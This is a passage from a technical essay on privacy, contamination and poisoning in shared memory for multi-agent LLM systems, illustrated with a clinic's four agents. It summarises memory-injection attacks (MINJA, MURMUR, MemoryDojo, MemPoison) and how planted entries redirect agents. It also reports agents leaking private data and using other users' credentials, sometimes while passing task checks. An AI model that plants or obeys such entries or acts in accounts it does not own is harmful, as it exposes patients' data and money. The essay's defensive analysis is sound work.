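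Gupta and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, one agent has all the information and talks to everyone, so its visibility violation rate is 100 percent by construction. In the centralised arrangement, each user has an agent and all messages pass through a coordinator. In the decentralised one, the users' agents message one another directly. The next table gives results for the centralised arrangement without memory. The agents were strictly instructed to put privacy first and share the absolute minimum.

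| Model | Unsuitable facts disclosed | Hidden facts that reached the wrong user's agent | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 18.1% | 13.0% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15.6% | 16.6% | 78.4% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.3% | 16.0% | 80.2% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.6% | 13.2% | 55.8% | 45.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% | 10.8% | 55.3% | 54.1% |
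| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 11.0% | 58.9% | 45.9% |

These results appear to come from a sample of 90 scenarios, ten per task, since the averages match those the paper reports for such a sample. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed the least, but it also gathered only about half of the information the decisions required, so part of its good score may come from sharing less information overall. Direct messaging lowered the rate of unsuitable disclosures for every model. Even so, in the best combination of model and arrangement (GPT-6 Astra, decentralised), 79.6 percent of runs either leaked something or missed a needed fact.

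The averages hide large differences between tasks. With a coordinator, Claude Fable 5.1 exposed 54.7 percent of the hidden facts when it assigned software tickets and 5.1 percent when it planned hospital discharges. A clinic therefore can't use the 13 percent figure to predict how much its own system will expose.

The models were quite good at withholding personal facts that had nothing to do with the task, such as a colleague's divorce or family quarrel. In the single-agent arrangement, GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed only 0.2 percent of them. It disclosed private facts far more often when they seemed useful. It revealed 35.7 percent of the private details attached to useful facts, such as the reason for Eli's absence, and 42.9 percent of the facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision.

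A further experiment supports this reading. On the ticket-assignment task, the same model disclosed 18.0 percent of the unsuitable facts. Adding a note that a detail was sensitive barely lowered the rate, to 16.5 percent. When the researchers also supplied a harmless version of the fact, such as "unavailable from ten to eleven", the rate fell to 5.9 percent. The harmless version without the note worked about as well, at 4.9 percent. The difficulty was apparently in finding a harmless replacement. Somebody has to prepare that replacement, and the clinic has already done so for one fact by giving the visit length its own field.

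### What a shared memory adds

The memory experiments in PiSAs are most directly relevant to the clinic's pool. With private memory, each agent condenses what it has seen into notes that only it can read. With shared memory, agents put their notes in one store that all of them can read and write. Hybrid memory gives each agent both private notes and access to the shared store. The figures below are for GPT-5.6 Sol in the centralised arrangement, with the strict privacy instruction.

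| Memory | Messages per run | Needed facts gathered | Unsuitable facts disclosed | Hidden facts that reached the wrong user's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 58.9% | 16.1% | 11.0% |
| Private | 12.3 | 54.3% | 13.7% | 10.1% |
| Shared | 5.7 | 66.4% | 12.4% | 34.8% |
| Hybrid | 6.1 | 65.5% | 11.8% | 36.5% |

With shared memory, the agents exchanged fewer than half as many messages and gathered more of the facts they needed. They also disclosed slightly fewer unsuitable facts, though sending fewer messages gave them fewer occasions to do so. But the share of hidden facts that reached the wrong user's agent more than tripled. In the decentralised arrangement, this share also rose, from 13.4 percent with either no memory or private memory to 34.4 percent with shared memory and 33.9 percent with hybrid memory.

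Part of this jump occurs because every agent can read a note in the shared store, whereas a message reaches only one recipient. The note is therefore a violation if even one user should not see the fact it contains. This is why the clinical agent may tell the billing agent about Ana's diagnosis but may not write it in the pool. The rest of the jump comes from the agents' choices. Although their instructions said that everyone could see the shared memory and ended the list of exclusions with "If in doubt, leave it out," the agents wrote about a third of the hidden facts there.

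Stronger privacy instructions reduced the leaks but did not stop them. In a smaller test with hybrid memory and a coordinator, 54.7 percent of the hidden facts reached the wrong user's agent with no privacy instruction, 46.9 percent with a mild one and 40.6 percent with the strict one. Adding a private store did not solve the problem either, because the agents had to choose which store each note belonged in and often chose wrongly.

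These experiments leave out two things that could make a real pool worse. Each run started with an empty memory, so entries could not build up over months of patients. The software also put the whole shared store into each agent's context instead of searching it, so the figures do not measure how often a similarity search returns an entry that the agent should not see. A search would show each agent less at a time, but an agent could still find a forbidden entry with the right query.

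### Comparing the two benchmarks

The 46.7 percent for memory in AgentLeak and the 34.8 percent in PiSAs measure different things, so the lower figure does not show that memory has become safer. The first is the share of runs in which at least one forbidden field got into memory. The second is the share of hidden facts that reached an agent working for the wrong user. The two papers also define a leak differently. El Yagoubi and colleagues count a field as leaked if the task did not need it in that channel, whoever the recipient is. Gupta and colleagues also consider whether the task needed the information, but they separately consider who may know it.

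This difference probably explains why the two disagree about memory. When runs are counted only by whether they leaked somewhere, a note that repeats a message adds nothing to the count, and AgentLeak found no additional leaking runs. The repetition can still matter when we consider who can read the note, because it may expose the fact to several more people's agents.

Both papers agree that a final output free of unsuitable information is poor evidence that the agents' internal messages were free of it too. In PiSAs, with a coordinator and no memory, GPT-5.6 Sol put 15.9 percent of the unsuitable facts into messages but only 8.0 percent into the summary it used for the decision. Both papers also found that restricting what agents share made them less effective at their tasks. The interceptor lowered task success by 4.7 points. In PiSAs, again with a coordinator and no memory, moving from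 no privacy instruction to the strict one cut the share of needed facts gathered from 87.5 to 55.4 percent.

AgentLeak and PiSAs differ on how well privacy instructions work. The instruction in AgentLeak barely reduced leakage through internal channels (from 31 to 29 percent), while the strict one in PiSAs reduced unsuitable facts in messages from 45.6 to 17.6 percent. PiSAs used an instruction written specifically for messages between agents and tested a much newer model, and either could explain the difference. Such an instruction is very easy to add, so a developer might as well use one, but 17.6 percent is far too high to rely on it for medical records.

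### Does sharing inside one system harm anyone?

A developer could object that none of this matters as long as the information stays inside the system. The clinic already has Ana's diagnosis. Two of its agents may be the same model running on the same machine, and when one passes her record to the other, no human learns anything new.

El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish between an agent sharing more than the task needs, the added risk this creates, and data reaching an unauthorised party. Their benchmark mainly measures the first, and they do not claim that every instance is a breach. They accept that an organisation may tolerate oversharing if it fully trusts its agents and secures its logs, although data-protection law may still require it to minimise internal sharing. The 41.7 percent figure is therefore mainly a rate of oversharing, not of privacy breaches.

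But agents with tools often pass on the information they receive, contrary to what the objection assumes. The clinic's scheduling agent, for example, writes to a booking tool whose history is stored by an outside vendor. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested each model on 100 scenarios and found that agents sent external tools private data that the task did not require in 62 to 86 percent of scenarios. The agents' logs contained such data even more often. If the scheduling agent's context includes a diagnosis it doesn't need, that diagnosis has a fair chance of ending up with the vendor or in the error log.

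The objection is even weaker when the system has several users. A visibility violation in PiSAs means that a fact has reached an agent working for someone who is not allowed to know it. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether that person then learned the fact, so the violation is an exposure rather than a disclosure. But exposure can easily lead to disclosure. In the laboratory example, the second user only had to ask an innocent question. When the ChatGPT cache bug of 2023 put data into the wrong session, some users saw the titles of other people's chats.

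No one knows how often internal leaks harm people. Both benchmarks use synthetic or anonymised records, and neither tracks whether a leak harmed a real person. I think the objection is reasonable for a system with one user, no outside tools and well-protected logs, but the clinic does not have such a system. If Ben asks the scheduling agent why he can't have the ten o'clock slot, and its context contains "Ana, depression, 40 minutes", only the model's judgement prevents the agent from telling him Ana's diagnosis.

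## How one party's entries change another party's results

Ben's remark that "morning" means after eleven isn't secret, and the scheduling agent may read it. The problem arises when the agent uses it to book a visit for Ana. A permission check on the agent would not block the entry, because the agent needs it whenever it books for Ben.

### Honest entries applied to the wrong person

Yang and colleagues tested how easily this happens when nobody intends harm. In their opening example, an agent answers questions about a patient database. One user asks for the number of patients "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months, and the agent stores the exchange. A later user asks the same question without the explanation. The agent reuses the stored meaning and answers 2, but the correct answer, for the calendar year, is 0.

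They distinguish three kinds of contamination. The clinic examples in the last column are invented.

| Kind | Example from the tests | What it could look like at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Microbiology cultures count as lab tests | "Morning" starts at eleven |
| Transformation | Visit counts appear only as "zero" or "nonzero" | One insurer's rounding rule turns Ana's 40 minutes into 60 |
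| Procedure | A ranking of procedures counts each patient once | The agent phones every patient before it confirms a booking, because Ben asked for a call |

The test compares two runs of the same task. Let S be the store before the first user's exchange and S⁺ the store after it. The researchers gave the later user's request x to the agent twice, once with the view R(S, u, x) and once with R(S⁺, u, x). They counted the run as contaminated if the added entry made the result worse.

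They used two systems. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records by writing code, and it stores past questions with the code that answered them. They ran it on two collections of real records, MIMIC-III and eICU. The other is an assistant that works in a simulated Slack workspace and has the whole message history in its context.

| Dataset | Meaning | Transformation | Procedure | Overall | Overall after cleaning |
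|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59.3% | 68.9% | 44.4% | 59.6% | 41% |
| eICU | 88.9% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 33% |
| Slack | 83.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 57.4% | 6% |

These rates apply only when a misleading entry is already in the store and a closely related request arrives, so they do not show how often products go wrong. The researchers wrote all 34 conventions by hand and chose each one because it would cause an error elsewhere. They then picked related tasks that the agent had completed correctly without the convention. In the hospital tests, the agent retrieved four of the five entries in memory, so it was almost certain to retrieve the misleading one. The researchers tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The samples were also small. MIMIC-III had at most 99 runs, from 11 conventions with up to three tasks each and three trials per task.

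In a pool with thousands of entries, the agent might retrieve others instead of Ben's remark. But if it did retrieve the remark, the clinic might not notice, because an offer of half past eleven looks like any other offer. On eICU, 98 percent of the contaminated failures were confident wrong answers, and in the other 2 percent the agent returned nothing.

### Why cleaning works better on conversation than on code

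The last column of the table shows the effect of a cleaning step. Before the system saves an exchange, a language model rewrites it. The rewrite keeps the core question, the facts and the steps needed for the solution, and removes personal preferences, local definitions and formatting requests. If the model cannot separate the two, the system saves nothing.

The cleaning step nearly eliminated contamination in Slack, where the store contains only conversation. EHRAgent's entries also contain code, which the step did not reliably change. In one case, a user asked how a patient's respiration had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The cleaning step removed the "size only" instruction from the stored question but did not change the code. A later user asked for the change from the first reading to the last.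 The agent copied the stored code and answered 26, when the correct answer was −1.

How much contamination remains after cleaning depends partly on where the convention sits in the code. A rounding rule may be a single function call, which a code filter could in principle find, but a procedure can affect which tables the code joins and in what order, so there is no single line to delete. Cleaning lowered procedural contamination only from 44 to 41 percent on MIMIC-III and from 64 to 50 percent on eICU. The amount also depends on how much the agent relies on old code. Transformation errors fell from 67 to 7 percent on eICU but only from 69 to 47 percent on MIMIC-III, whose more complicated tables make it harder for the agent to write a new query.

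The clinic would face the same problem if the scheduling agent saved its calendar queries for reuse. Even if someone deleted Ben's explanation from the pool, the saved query would still contain "start time after 11:00". Yang and colleagues suggest storing a cleaned description of the task and having the agent write new code from it each time.

### Whose account is it?

Some entries let an agent act as well as answer. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied agents that find another user's password in shared memory. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and separated three events: another person's credential reaches the prompt (E), the agent acts in that person's account (B), and the account changes (S). In AppWorld each event requires the one before it, so

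Pr(S) = Pr(E) × Pr(B | E) × Pr(S | B)

The first factor was large. With a store of 763 past logins, the search returned somebody else's credential for 84.7 percent of the apps the tasks required. The second factor was small, since a DeepSeek model acted in another person's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user.

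The researchers then built a high-risk case by replacing the user's credential for one app with another user's valid credential and varying the wording around it. The table shows the number of runs, out of 35 per model, in which the agent used the other user's account.

| Wording in memory | DeepSeek | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.7 | All seven models (245 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My" saved login, no owner named | 31 | 31 | 28 | 28 | 209 |
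| The same, with the owner in a tag at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 0 | 116 |
| Note about an earlier session, no owner named | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 60 |
| The same note, "for" a named owner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows differ only in the owner's name. With an earlier group of tasks included, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. A general rule reduced misuse much less. When the researchers left the saved logins unlabelled and told the agent to use a credential only if it belonged to the requester, misuse fell from 31 to 13 runs for DeepSeek and from 31 to 25 for Claude Sonnet 5.

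This was a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents misuse accounts. According to the wording in the first row, the agent could log in directly with "my" credentials, so using them was arguably just following instructions. Misuse nearly disappeared when memory also held the user's own credential. However, when the memory contained no errors, notes that named owners led each model to succeed at three to five fewer tasks.

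Suppose a clinic's shared pool has no insurance number for Ben but contains a line that reads "insurance number on file", followed by Ana's number. The billing agent might file Ben's claim under Ana's policy. Labeling the line "Ana's insurance number" would make that much less likely, provided the name is right. When the memory wrongly named the requester as the owner, DeepSeek used the other person's account in 13 of 35 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 19 of 35. The software should therefore take the owner's name from the authenticated session instead of letting a model infer it.

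Checking that the task succeeded would not reliably catch the error. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using someone else's account. In one of them, it used the other person's saved card to buy the earbuds the user wanted.

### One appointment, two agents

Entries can also cause harm when they concern the right person. Suppose the scheduling agent reads that Ana prefers mornings and starts planning her next visit. Meanwhile, Ana tells the intake agent that she has a new job and can only come in the evening, and the intake agent updates her record. A minute later, the scheduling agent books Tuesday at 9:30 a.m. and saves its own copy of the record, which still lists "mornings".

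If saving replaces the old record, Ana's new preference is gone. If the store only adds entries, it now contains both "evenings" and "mornings". The outdated entry has the later timestamp, so a rule that picks the newest entry would pick the wrong one.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) models an agent's update to shared memory as a generation phase, in which the agent works out what it will write, and a write phase, in which it commits everything at once. Other agents can change the store between the agent's read and its write, and a language model may take long enough for this to matter. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) mentions "stale-generation" among the anomalies that arise when concurrent writes race. Common memory products offer little protection against this. According to *S-Bus* (2026), Letta, Zep, Mem0 and LangMem all assume that each item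 has a single writer and provide no transactions across agents.

The usual standard for avoiding such anomalies is serializability, which requires the result to match what would have happened if the agents had run one after another, in some order. Ana's case fails this test because she has a morning appointment and a record that lists "mornings", which neither order would produce. If the intake agent had gone first, she would have an evening appointment. If the scheduling agent had gone first, she would have a morning appointment, but her record would list "evenings".

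Existing systems avoid conflicts by running one agent at a time, dividing up what each may write, or giving each agent a copy and merging the copies later (*CoAgent*, 2026). *CoAgent* also argues that a language model can tell a real conflict from a harmless overlap. For example, if the billing agent had added a procedure code while the scheduling agent was planning, the booking could stand. Dividing up the writes would suit the clinic because each field already has one intended writer. It would preserve Ana's new preference, but the scheduling agent would still need to check for changes before confirming the booking.

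An entry can go stale without any race. Ana's new job may come with a new insurer, which makes her old policy number wrong even though she never mentioned it. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which a new fact implicitly invalidates an old one. Conflicts that spread to related facts, like Ana's policy number, were especially hard. Models could also recognise that a memory was outdated but fail to use the update, and questions that assumed the old fact easily misled them. A request to "book Ana's usual morning slot" could therefore get her a morning visit even with the correction in the agent's context.

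### Summaries that drop the conditions

Ana might have said, "I can probably do mornings until the end of the month." If a summary records this as "Ana prefers mornings," it omits her doubt and the end date, so the scheduling agent can't tell that the entry needs checking.

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) found that two memory products that turn conversations into short facts, mem0 and LangMem, routinely record casual remarks as confident statements. Given a casual remark that a user called Alice had been promoted, both stored a confident statement that she was an administrator, for all five phrasings of the remark. A store that kept the original words did not introduce this claim.

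The change in wording affected what agents did. Kwon falsely told five models that Alice was an administrator and asked them to decide on access requests. When the statement was unqualified, they granted 81 percent of the requests, the maximum possible given the mix of requests. With "Alice is probably an admin", the two Claude models granted none and the other three granted 24 to 40 percent. The word "reportedly" hardly helped, because four of the five models treated it exactly like an unqualified statement.

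Attributing the statement to "a user" made little difference for most models. This differs from the finding on credentials, probably because an agent can compare an account's owner with the person it is serving, but "a user" doesn't identify anyone to compare.

This failure can happen without an attacker. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice had been an administrator but had lost the role. When the correction came up in the same session, both products updated the entry and the agent granted no improper requests. But when the correction happened elsewhere, both kept the old role as a plain fact, and the agent granted 69 percent of requests with mem0 and 75 percent with LangMem. Similarly, if Ana tells the receptionist about her new hours and nobody enters them, the summary will still give her old hours as fact.

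A summary can also lose the limits on what an entry may authorise. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, wrote pairs of histories containing the same claim. The user stated it in one history, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise the later action, such as a third-party report. They tested seven methods of writing memories with each of seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some unauthorised claims looked authorised in the stored memory. The remaining combination stored none of those claims.

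On average, the systems kept 26.0 percent of the unauthorised claims and gave too much authority to 17.8 percent of all such claims, so they dropped the restriction from about two-thirds of the claims they kept. Agents that received such memories without any record of authority took the unauthorised action in 50.3 percent of cases. One remedy is to add labels that record the source.

Better instructions for the summarising model also help. In one test by Zhan and colleagues, the model had to keep the claim. Telling it to also preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement cut the share of claims given too much authority from 55.8 to 9.9 percent. When Kwon told the model to keep the speaker's doubt, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45 to 10 percent, and confident true statements remained usable.

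Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, had a model summarise hostile conversations. The summaries passed a standard toxicity filter, but agents that read them wrote more hostile messages than agents that read neutral summaries. Cleaning the conversation before summarising it substantially reduced the effect, but cleaning only the finished summary could leave it in place.

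Kwon recommends checking a second source for decisions with serious consequences. When agents could compare the false memory with a reliable staff directory, all three models tested made the right decision every time. The experiments used small, constructed scenarios, and the directory was correct by design. At the clinic, asking Ana to confirm the time would serve the same purpose.

### Planted entries

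An attacker can exploit this. Earlier attacks on agent memory mostly required the attacker to have edit access to the store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that when all users share one memory, an ordinary user can plant entries just by asking questions. The paper calls this attack MINJA.

In the medical version, the attacker's questions lead the agent to write a false connection between two patients into its reasoning. The agent stores the exchange as an example of past work. When someone later asks about the first patient's prescription, the agent retrieves the example, repeats the false connection and looks up the second patient's prescription. Across three agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the attack placed malicious records in memory 98.2 percent of the time on average and produced the intended false reasoning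 76.8 percent of the time.

The agent writes the harmful reasoning itself, so a clinic cannot assume an entry is safe just because one of its own agents wrote it. User feedback is also a weak safeguard, because the systems studied used it to help decide which exchanges to keep, and an attacker could approve the planted entry.

A filter can treat instructions inside a document as suspicious, but in a shared workspace, colleagues are supposed to give the agent instructions. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks in which one user presents a harmful rule as a policy for everyone. The attacks succeeded in 84.9 percent of tests with Claude Sonnet 4 and 69.4 percent with GPT-4.1. An input filter reduced these rates to 56.3 and 43.3 percent. Standard attacks hidden in documents and other tool results succeeded at most 3.8 percent of the time with the same models.

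The planted rules also lasted. When five other tasks ran in the same session, most successful attacks affected at least four of them. Patlan and colleagues then sorted users into groups by task and let the agent use only the current group's history. No attack crossed into another group, but success on ordinary Slack tasks fell from 81.3 to 66.7 percent, partly because the sorting model made mistakes. Grouping also doesn't protect other members of the attacker's group. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

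### How far one planted entry reaches

Newer models are still vulnerable, but how vulnerable they are depends heavily on the memory system. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) put one malicious instruction into a single tool result and followed it through later tasks. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, before the researchers tuned the instruction to each system.

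| Memory system | Runs in which the poison entered memory | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks it affected | Runs with at least one affected task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |

Whether a system stores the poison therefore does little to predict the eventual damage. Graphiti stored it almost every time, but its search returns facts about how things are related instead of the original text, and those facts can omit the instruction. Mem0 extracts facts when it writes to memory, which may explain why it stored the poison less often. Tuning the instruction to the memory system raised the share of affected runs to between 30 and 71 percent.

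The poison had less effect in a memory that already held about 50 harmless conversations, which competed with it for retrieval. It then affected at most 5.3 percent of later tasks, and none with Letta. A clinic's pool would probably already contain other entries, so these lower figures may be the better guide, but even one diverted insurance number is serious.

Poisoned entries can also multiply, because an agent that follows a planted instruction may record what it did, and the new entry then contains the instruction too. With A-MEM, about 40 percent of the later tasks that retrieved poison retrieved at least one such copy. In 8 percent, they retrieved only copies, so deleting the original would not have helped. The tests used one agent and introduced the poison through a tool, so they do not measure spread between users.

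### Why checking entries one by one misses harm

Many defences inspect each new entry before saving it. This can catch entries that are harmful by themselves, but an agent's response depends on everything it retrieves. Suppose one entry records that the clinic has a second address for insurance questions, and another records that this address now handles policy numbers. Both look harmless and might be true. If a third entry lists an attacker's address as the second address, the billing agent could then send Ana's policy number there.

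*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,227 cases and ten models. The next table gives the average share of cases in which the agent produced the attacker's intended response.

| Type of attack | No defence | Consistency check on each new entry |
|---|---|---|
| One openly harmful entry | 45.4% | 4.8% |
| Several plausible entries that do harm together | 51.7% | 22.5% |
| One entry that has no effect until a particular task comes up | 76.7% | 27.8% |

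The check stopped almost all of the openly harmful entries but let through far more of the others. A stricter check could block more, but it would also reject honest entries, since the pieces of a combined attack may be indistinguishable from them. The attacker's main obstacle is that the agent has to retrieve all the pieces at once. When it did, they caused the harmful response in 83.6 percent of cases.

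Defences at retrieval have the opposite strengths. One that favours reliable sources reduced the rate for combined attacks to 17.0 percent but left the rate for openly harmful entries at 43.7 percent. Combining several defences cut the overall rate from 62.6 to 10.7 percent.

### Telling contamination, staleness and poisoning apart

When Ana complains about being offered half past eleven, the operator first has to find the entry responsible. Gao and colleagues use a removal test that suits this purpose. Let r be the agent's response with everything it retrieved, and r₋ᵢ its response to the same request without entry i. The influence of that entry is

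Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ)

where d measures how different the two responses are. If the offer changes to nine o'clock once Ben's remark is gone, the remark caused the problem. The operator should repeat each run a few times, because a model's answers can vary anyway.

Removing entries one at a time can mislead the operator. If the pool contains two copies of Ben's remark, deleting either one changes nothing, so both look harmless. The operator then has to remove related entries together. If it takes several entries together to produce the wrong answer, removing any one of them fixes it, and the operator may wrongly conclude that the others are safe.

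The removal test identifies a cause without explaining how it came to do harm. For that, the operator needs the entry's history.

| Question | Contamination | Staleness | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the entry ever right? | Yes, and it still is for the person or task it came from | Yes, until something changed | Usually not, though each piece of a combined attack may look true |
| Who gets the wrong result? | Somebody other than the person it was meant for | Often the very person it describes | Whoever the attacker chose, or everyone who asks for a certain task |
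| When does the trouble begin? | After another person's exchange enters the store | After a change outside the store, often with no new entry | After a new entry, possibly much later when the right task comes up |
| What corrects the result? | Hiding the entry from this task and keeping it for its own | Replacing it with the current fact | Removing it along with its copies and companion pieces |

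An honest mistake can look just like poisoning, because in both cases the entry was wrong from the start. Similarly, Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, says in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that an instruction that persists may be an outdated rule or a successful manipulation. Habler recommends tracking where entries came from, giving them expiry dates and quarantining corrupted ones quickly.

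An entry should raise suspicion of an attack if it sets a rule for other people's cases, directs money or data to a new destination, or comes from someone with no authority over the matter. None of these is proof, since an office manager may legitimately announce a new billing address. If the entry has no recorded writer, source or date, the operator may be unable to tell from the store whether it is genuine. The clinic should then stop sending insurance numbers to the new address until a member of staff has confirmed it through another channel.

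## Deciding which flows are allowed

The rule "Keep health data private" doesn't help the clinic, because the clinical agent can't work without health data. The developers need rules that specify who may send what information to whom, about which patient, and under what conditions.

### What a rule has to specify

Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech built a theory of privacy, contextual integrity, around this kind of description. According to Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, a flow respects privacy if it fits the norms of its social setting, such as healthcare or education. Each norm has five parameters. For one of the clinic's flows, they might be:

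- sender: the clinical agent
- recipient: the scheduling agent
- subject: Ana
- type of information: visit length
- transmission principle (the condition on the flow): only while a booking request for Ana is open

A rule that omits one of these is ambiguous. If the rule omits the subject, the scheduling agent could use Ana's 40 minutes for Ben, and if it omits the condition, the agent could look them up a year later. Nissenbaum cites two large survey experiments in which people were sensitive to all five parameters.

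The theory treats privacy and secrecy as different things. Ana gives up no privacy when she tells her doctor about her low mood, because patients are supposed to tell doctors such things. Nissenbaum also rejects the idea that privacy means minimising data, so a flow can be appropriate even if nobody needs it. This is a problem for the clinic because agents tend to pass on whatever they receive, so its developers have to check both whether healthcare norms allow a flow and whether the task needs it.

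The five parameters also leave out how the recipient uses the information, which was the problem with Ben's remark about mornings. Anupam Datta, who has worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, has argued for adding use as a sixth parameter, and Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded. The clinic should include it in its rules. If a rule says the remark may be used only to book Ben's visits, then using it to offer Ana half past eleven breaks that rule.

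For many flows, the developers can start from what people did before agents. A receptionist knew when Ana was free but didn't read her notes. Nissenbaum favors established norms by default, then judges a new flow by the interests of the people affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. In healthcare, patients who fear that information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, so putting every intake transcript into the pool would need a better justification than convenience. Nissenbaum acknowledges that an established norm may serve only the powerful, so the developers need to check old office habits too.

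### Norms as formal rules

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses part of this theory in temporal logic, which can state conditions about past and future events. For example, a rule can require that a patient has already consented, or that the sender notifies her afterwards. The paper reports that the logic can express many of the privacy requirements in US law, including those of HIPAA.

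The rules come in two kinds. A positive norm states that a transmission may take place if a condition holds, and a negative norm states that it may take place only if a condition holds. As Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, explain, a transmission t has to satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies to it:

permitted(t) = (p₁(t) or p₂(t) or …) and (n₁(t) and n₂(t) and …)

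HIPAA contains both positive and negative norms. One positive norm lets a clinic disclose health information for treatment. A negative norm requires the patient's authorisation, with some exceptions, for any use or disclosure of psychotherapy notes. If the clinical agent tries to send a therapist's notes on Ana to an outside specialist, the transmission satisfies the treatment clause, but the psychotherapy clause forbids it unless Ana has authorised it. The formula also forbids any transmission that satisfies no positive norm, including any that the clinic forgot to list.

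Types of information can be nested, which saves work. Psychotherapy notes are a kind of health information, so a ban on sending health information also covers them. The clinic can likewise define "clinical information" to include symptoms and diagnosis and write one ban for both.

Datta and colleagues warn that software cannot check every condition, because some depend on a purpose or a belief. For example, no log entry proves that an agent read a record "for treatment". The clinic can often use a condition that software can check instead, such as whether there is an open booking request. This is imperfect, because an agent that can open requests could open one just to read the record.

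### From a task to a list of flows

It is tempting to go through the stored fields and ask whether each might be useful, but almost anything might be. Starting from the result gives a shorter list:

1. Write down what the task has to produce. For a booking, this is a date, a time and a length for one patient, and a confirmation sent to that patient.
2. List the facts that could change the result.
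3. Cut each fact down to the part that changes it.
4. Give what remains a sender, a recipient, a subject, a type, a condition and a use.
5. Work out what each recipient could infer from everything it would then hold.
6. Forbid all other flows.

For step 2, the developers can imagine two records, x and x′, that differ only in one field. The task needs that field if, for some such pair,

result(x) ≠ result(x′)

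The booking changes if Ana's visit length changes from 40 minutes to 20, but not if her diagnosis changes from depression to asthma and the visit stays at 40 minutes. If the clinic wants patients with depression to have a quieter waiting time, the diagnosis does affect the booking, but the clinical agent can record "quiet time preferred" as a separate field.

Whether a task needs one fact can depend on another. In the hospital discharge task that Gupta and colleagues wrote for their benchmark, a patient who is not clinically stable has to stay in hospital. The other two facts, whether the patient can walk unaided and whether they have support at home, matter only if the patient is stable. An agent that asks about stability first can sometimes decide without learning the other two. A fixed list would release all three facts every time.

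The list also depends on how the agent does the job. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that different routes to one goal may involve different data and services. Permission to read a document also doesn't imply permission to transmit it. If the scheduling agent confirms visits through an outside calling service, that service receives whatever Ana says on the phone. Sending a text message would disclose less, so the developers should choose the route before listing the flows.

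Some of the systems in the survey automate part of this. MiniScope selects permissions that cover a proposed plan, and Conseca derives policies from context that the developer has marked as trusted. Task Shield checks whether an action contributes to the user's task, but Zhou and Zhang note that an action's relevance to the task doesn't give an agent authority to take it. A model's draft could save the clinic time, but someone responsible for the data should still approve it, given how often the models in Gupta and colleagues' tests misjudged what was appropriate to share.

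### The clinic's matrix

Applying the procedure to the clinic's four agents gives this matrix:

| Field | Intake | Clinical | Scheduling | Billing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details | Writes | – | Reads | Reads |
| Preferred times | Writes | – | Reads | – |
| Symptoms | Writes | Reads | – | – |
| Diagnosis | – | Writes | – | – |
| Visit length | – | Writes | Reads | – |
| Procedure code | – | Writes | – | Reads |
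| Insurance number | Writes | – | – | Reads |

It permits 14 of the 28 cells, while an open pool exposes all 28. Seven of the 14 belong to the agent that writes the field, which already has the information and may not need to read it back later. In the remaining 21 of the 28 cells, an agent would read something another agent wrote, and the clinic's work needs only seven of those.

A real clinic would probably need some changes. For instance, many insurers want a diagnosis code with a claim, so the clinic could let the billing agent read that code while a claim to such an insurer is open. Adding any cell should require a similar decision, with a stated reason and a condition.

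The matrix applies to one patient at a time. When the scheduling agent books for Ben, it may read three of Ben's fields and none of Ana's. Four agents, two patients' tasks and 14 fields in the pool make 112 combinations, and the matrix permits 28 of them.

Ben's task never requires any of Ana's seven fields, but her appointment can affect it, because Ben can't have ten o'clock if she already has it. The scheduling agent therefore needs to be told that the slot is taken, but not who has it. Better still, the calendar software could work out the free slots and give the agent only those. The agent would then have no information about Ana to reveal when Ben asks why he can't come at ten.

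### Splitting a mixed fact

People often give a reason along with a constraint. Ana might tell the intake agent, "I can't do Tuesdays from 10 to 11, because I see my psychiatrist then." The scheduling agent needs the constraint but not the reason. A rule that allows or blocks the whole sentence would either reveal that Ana sees a psychiatrist or withhold the constraint.

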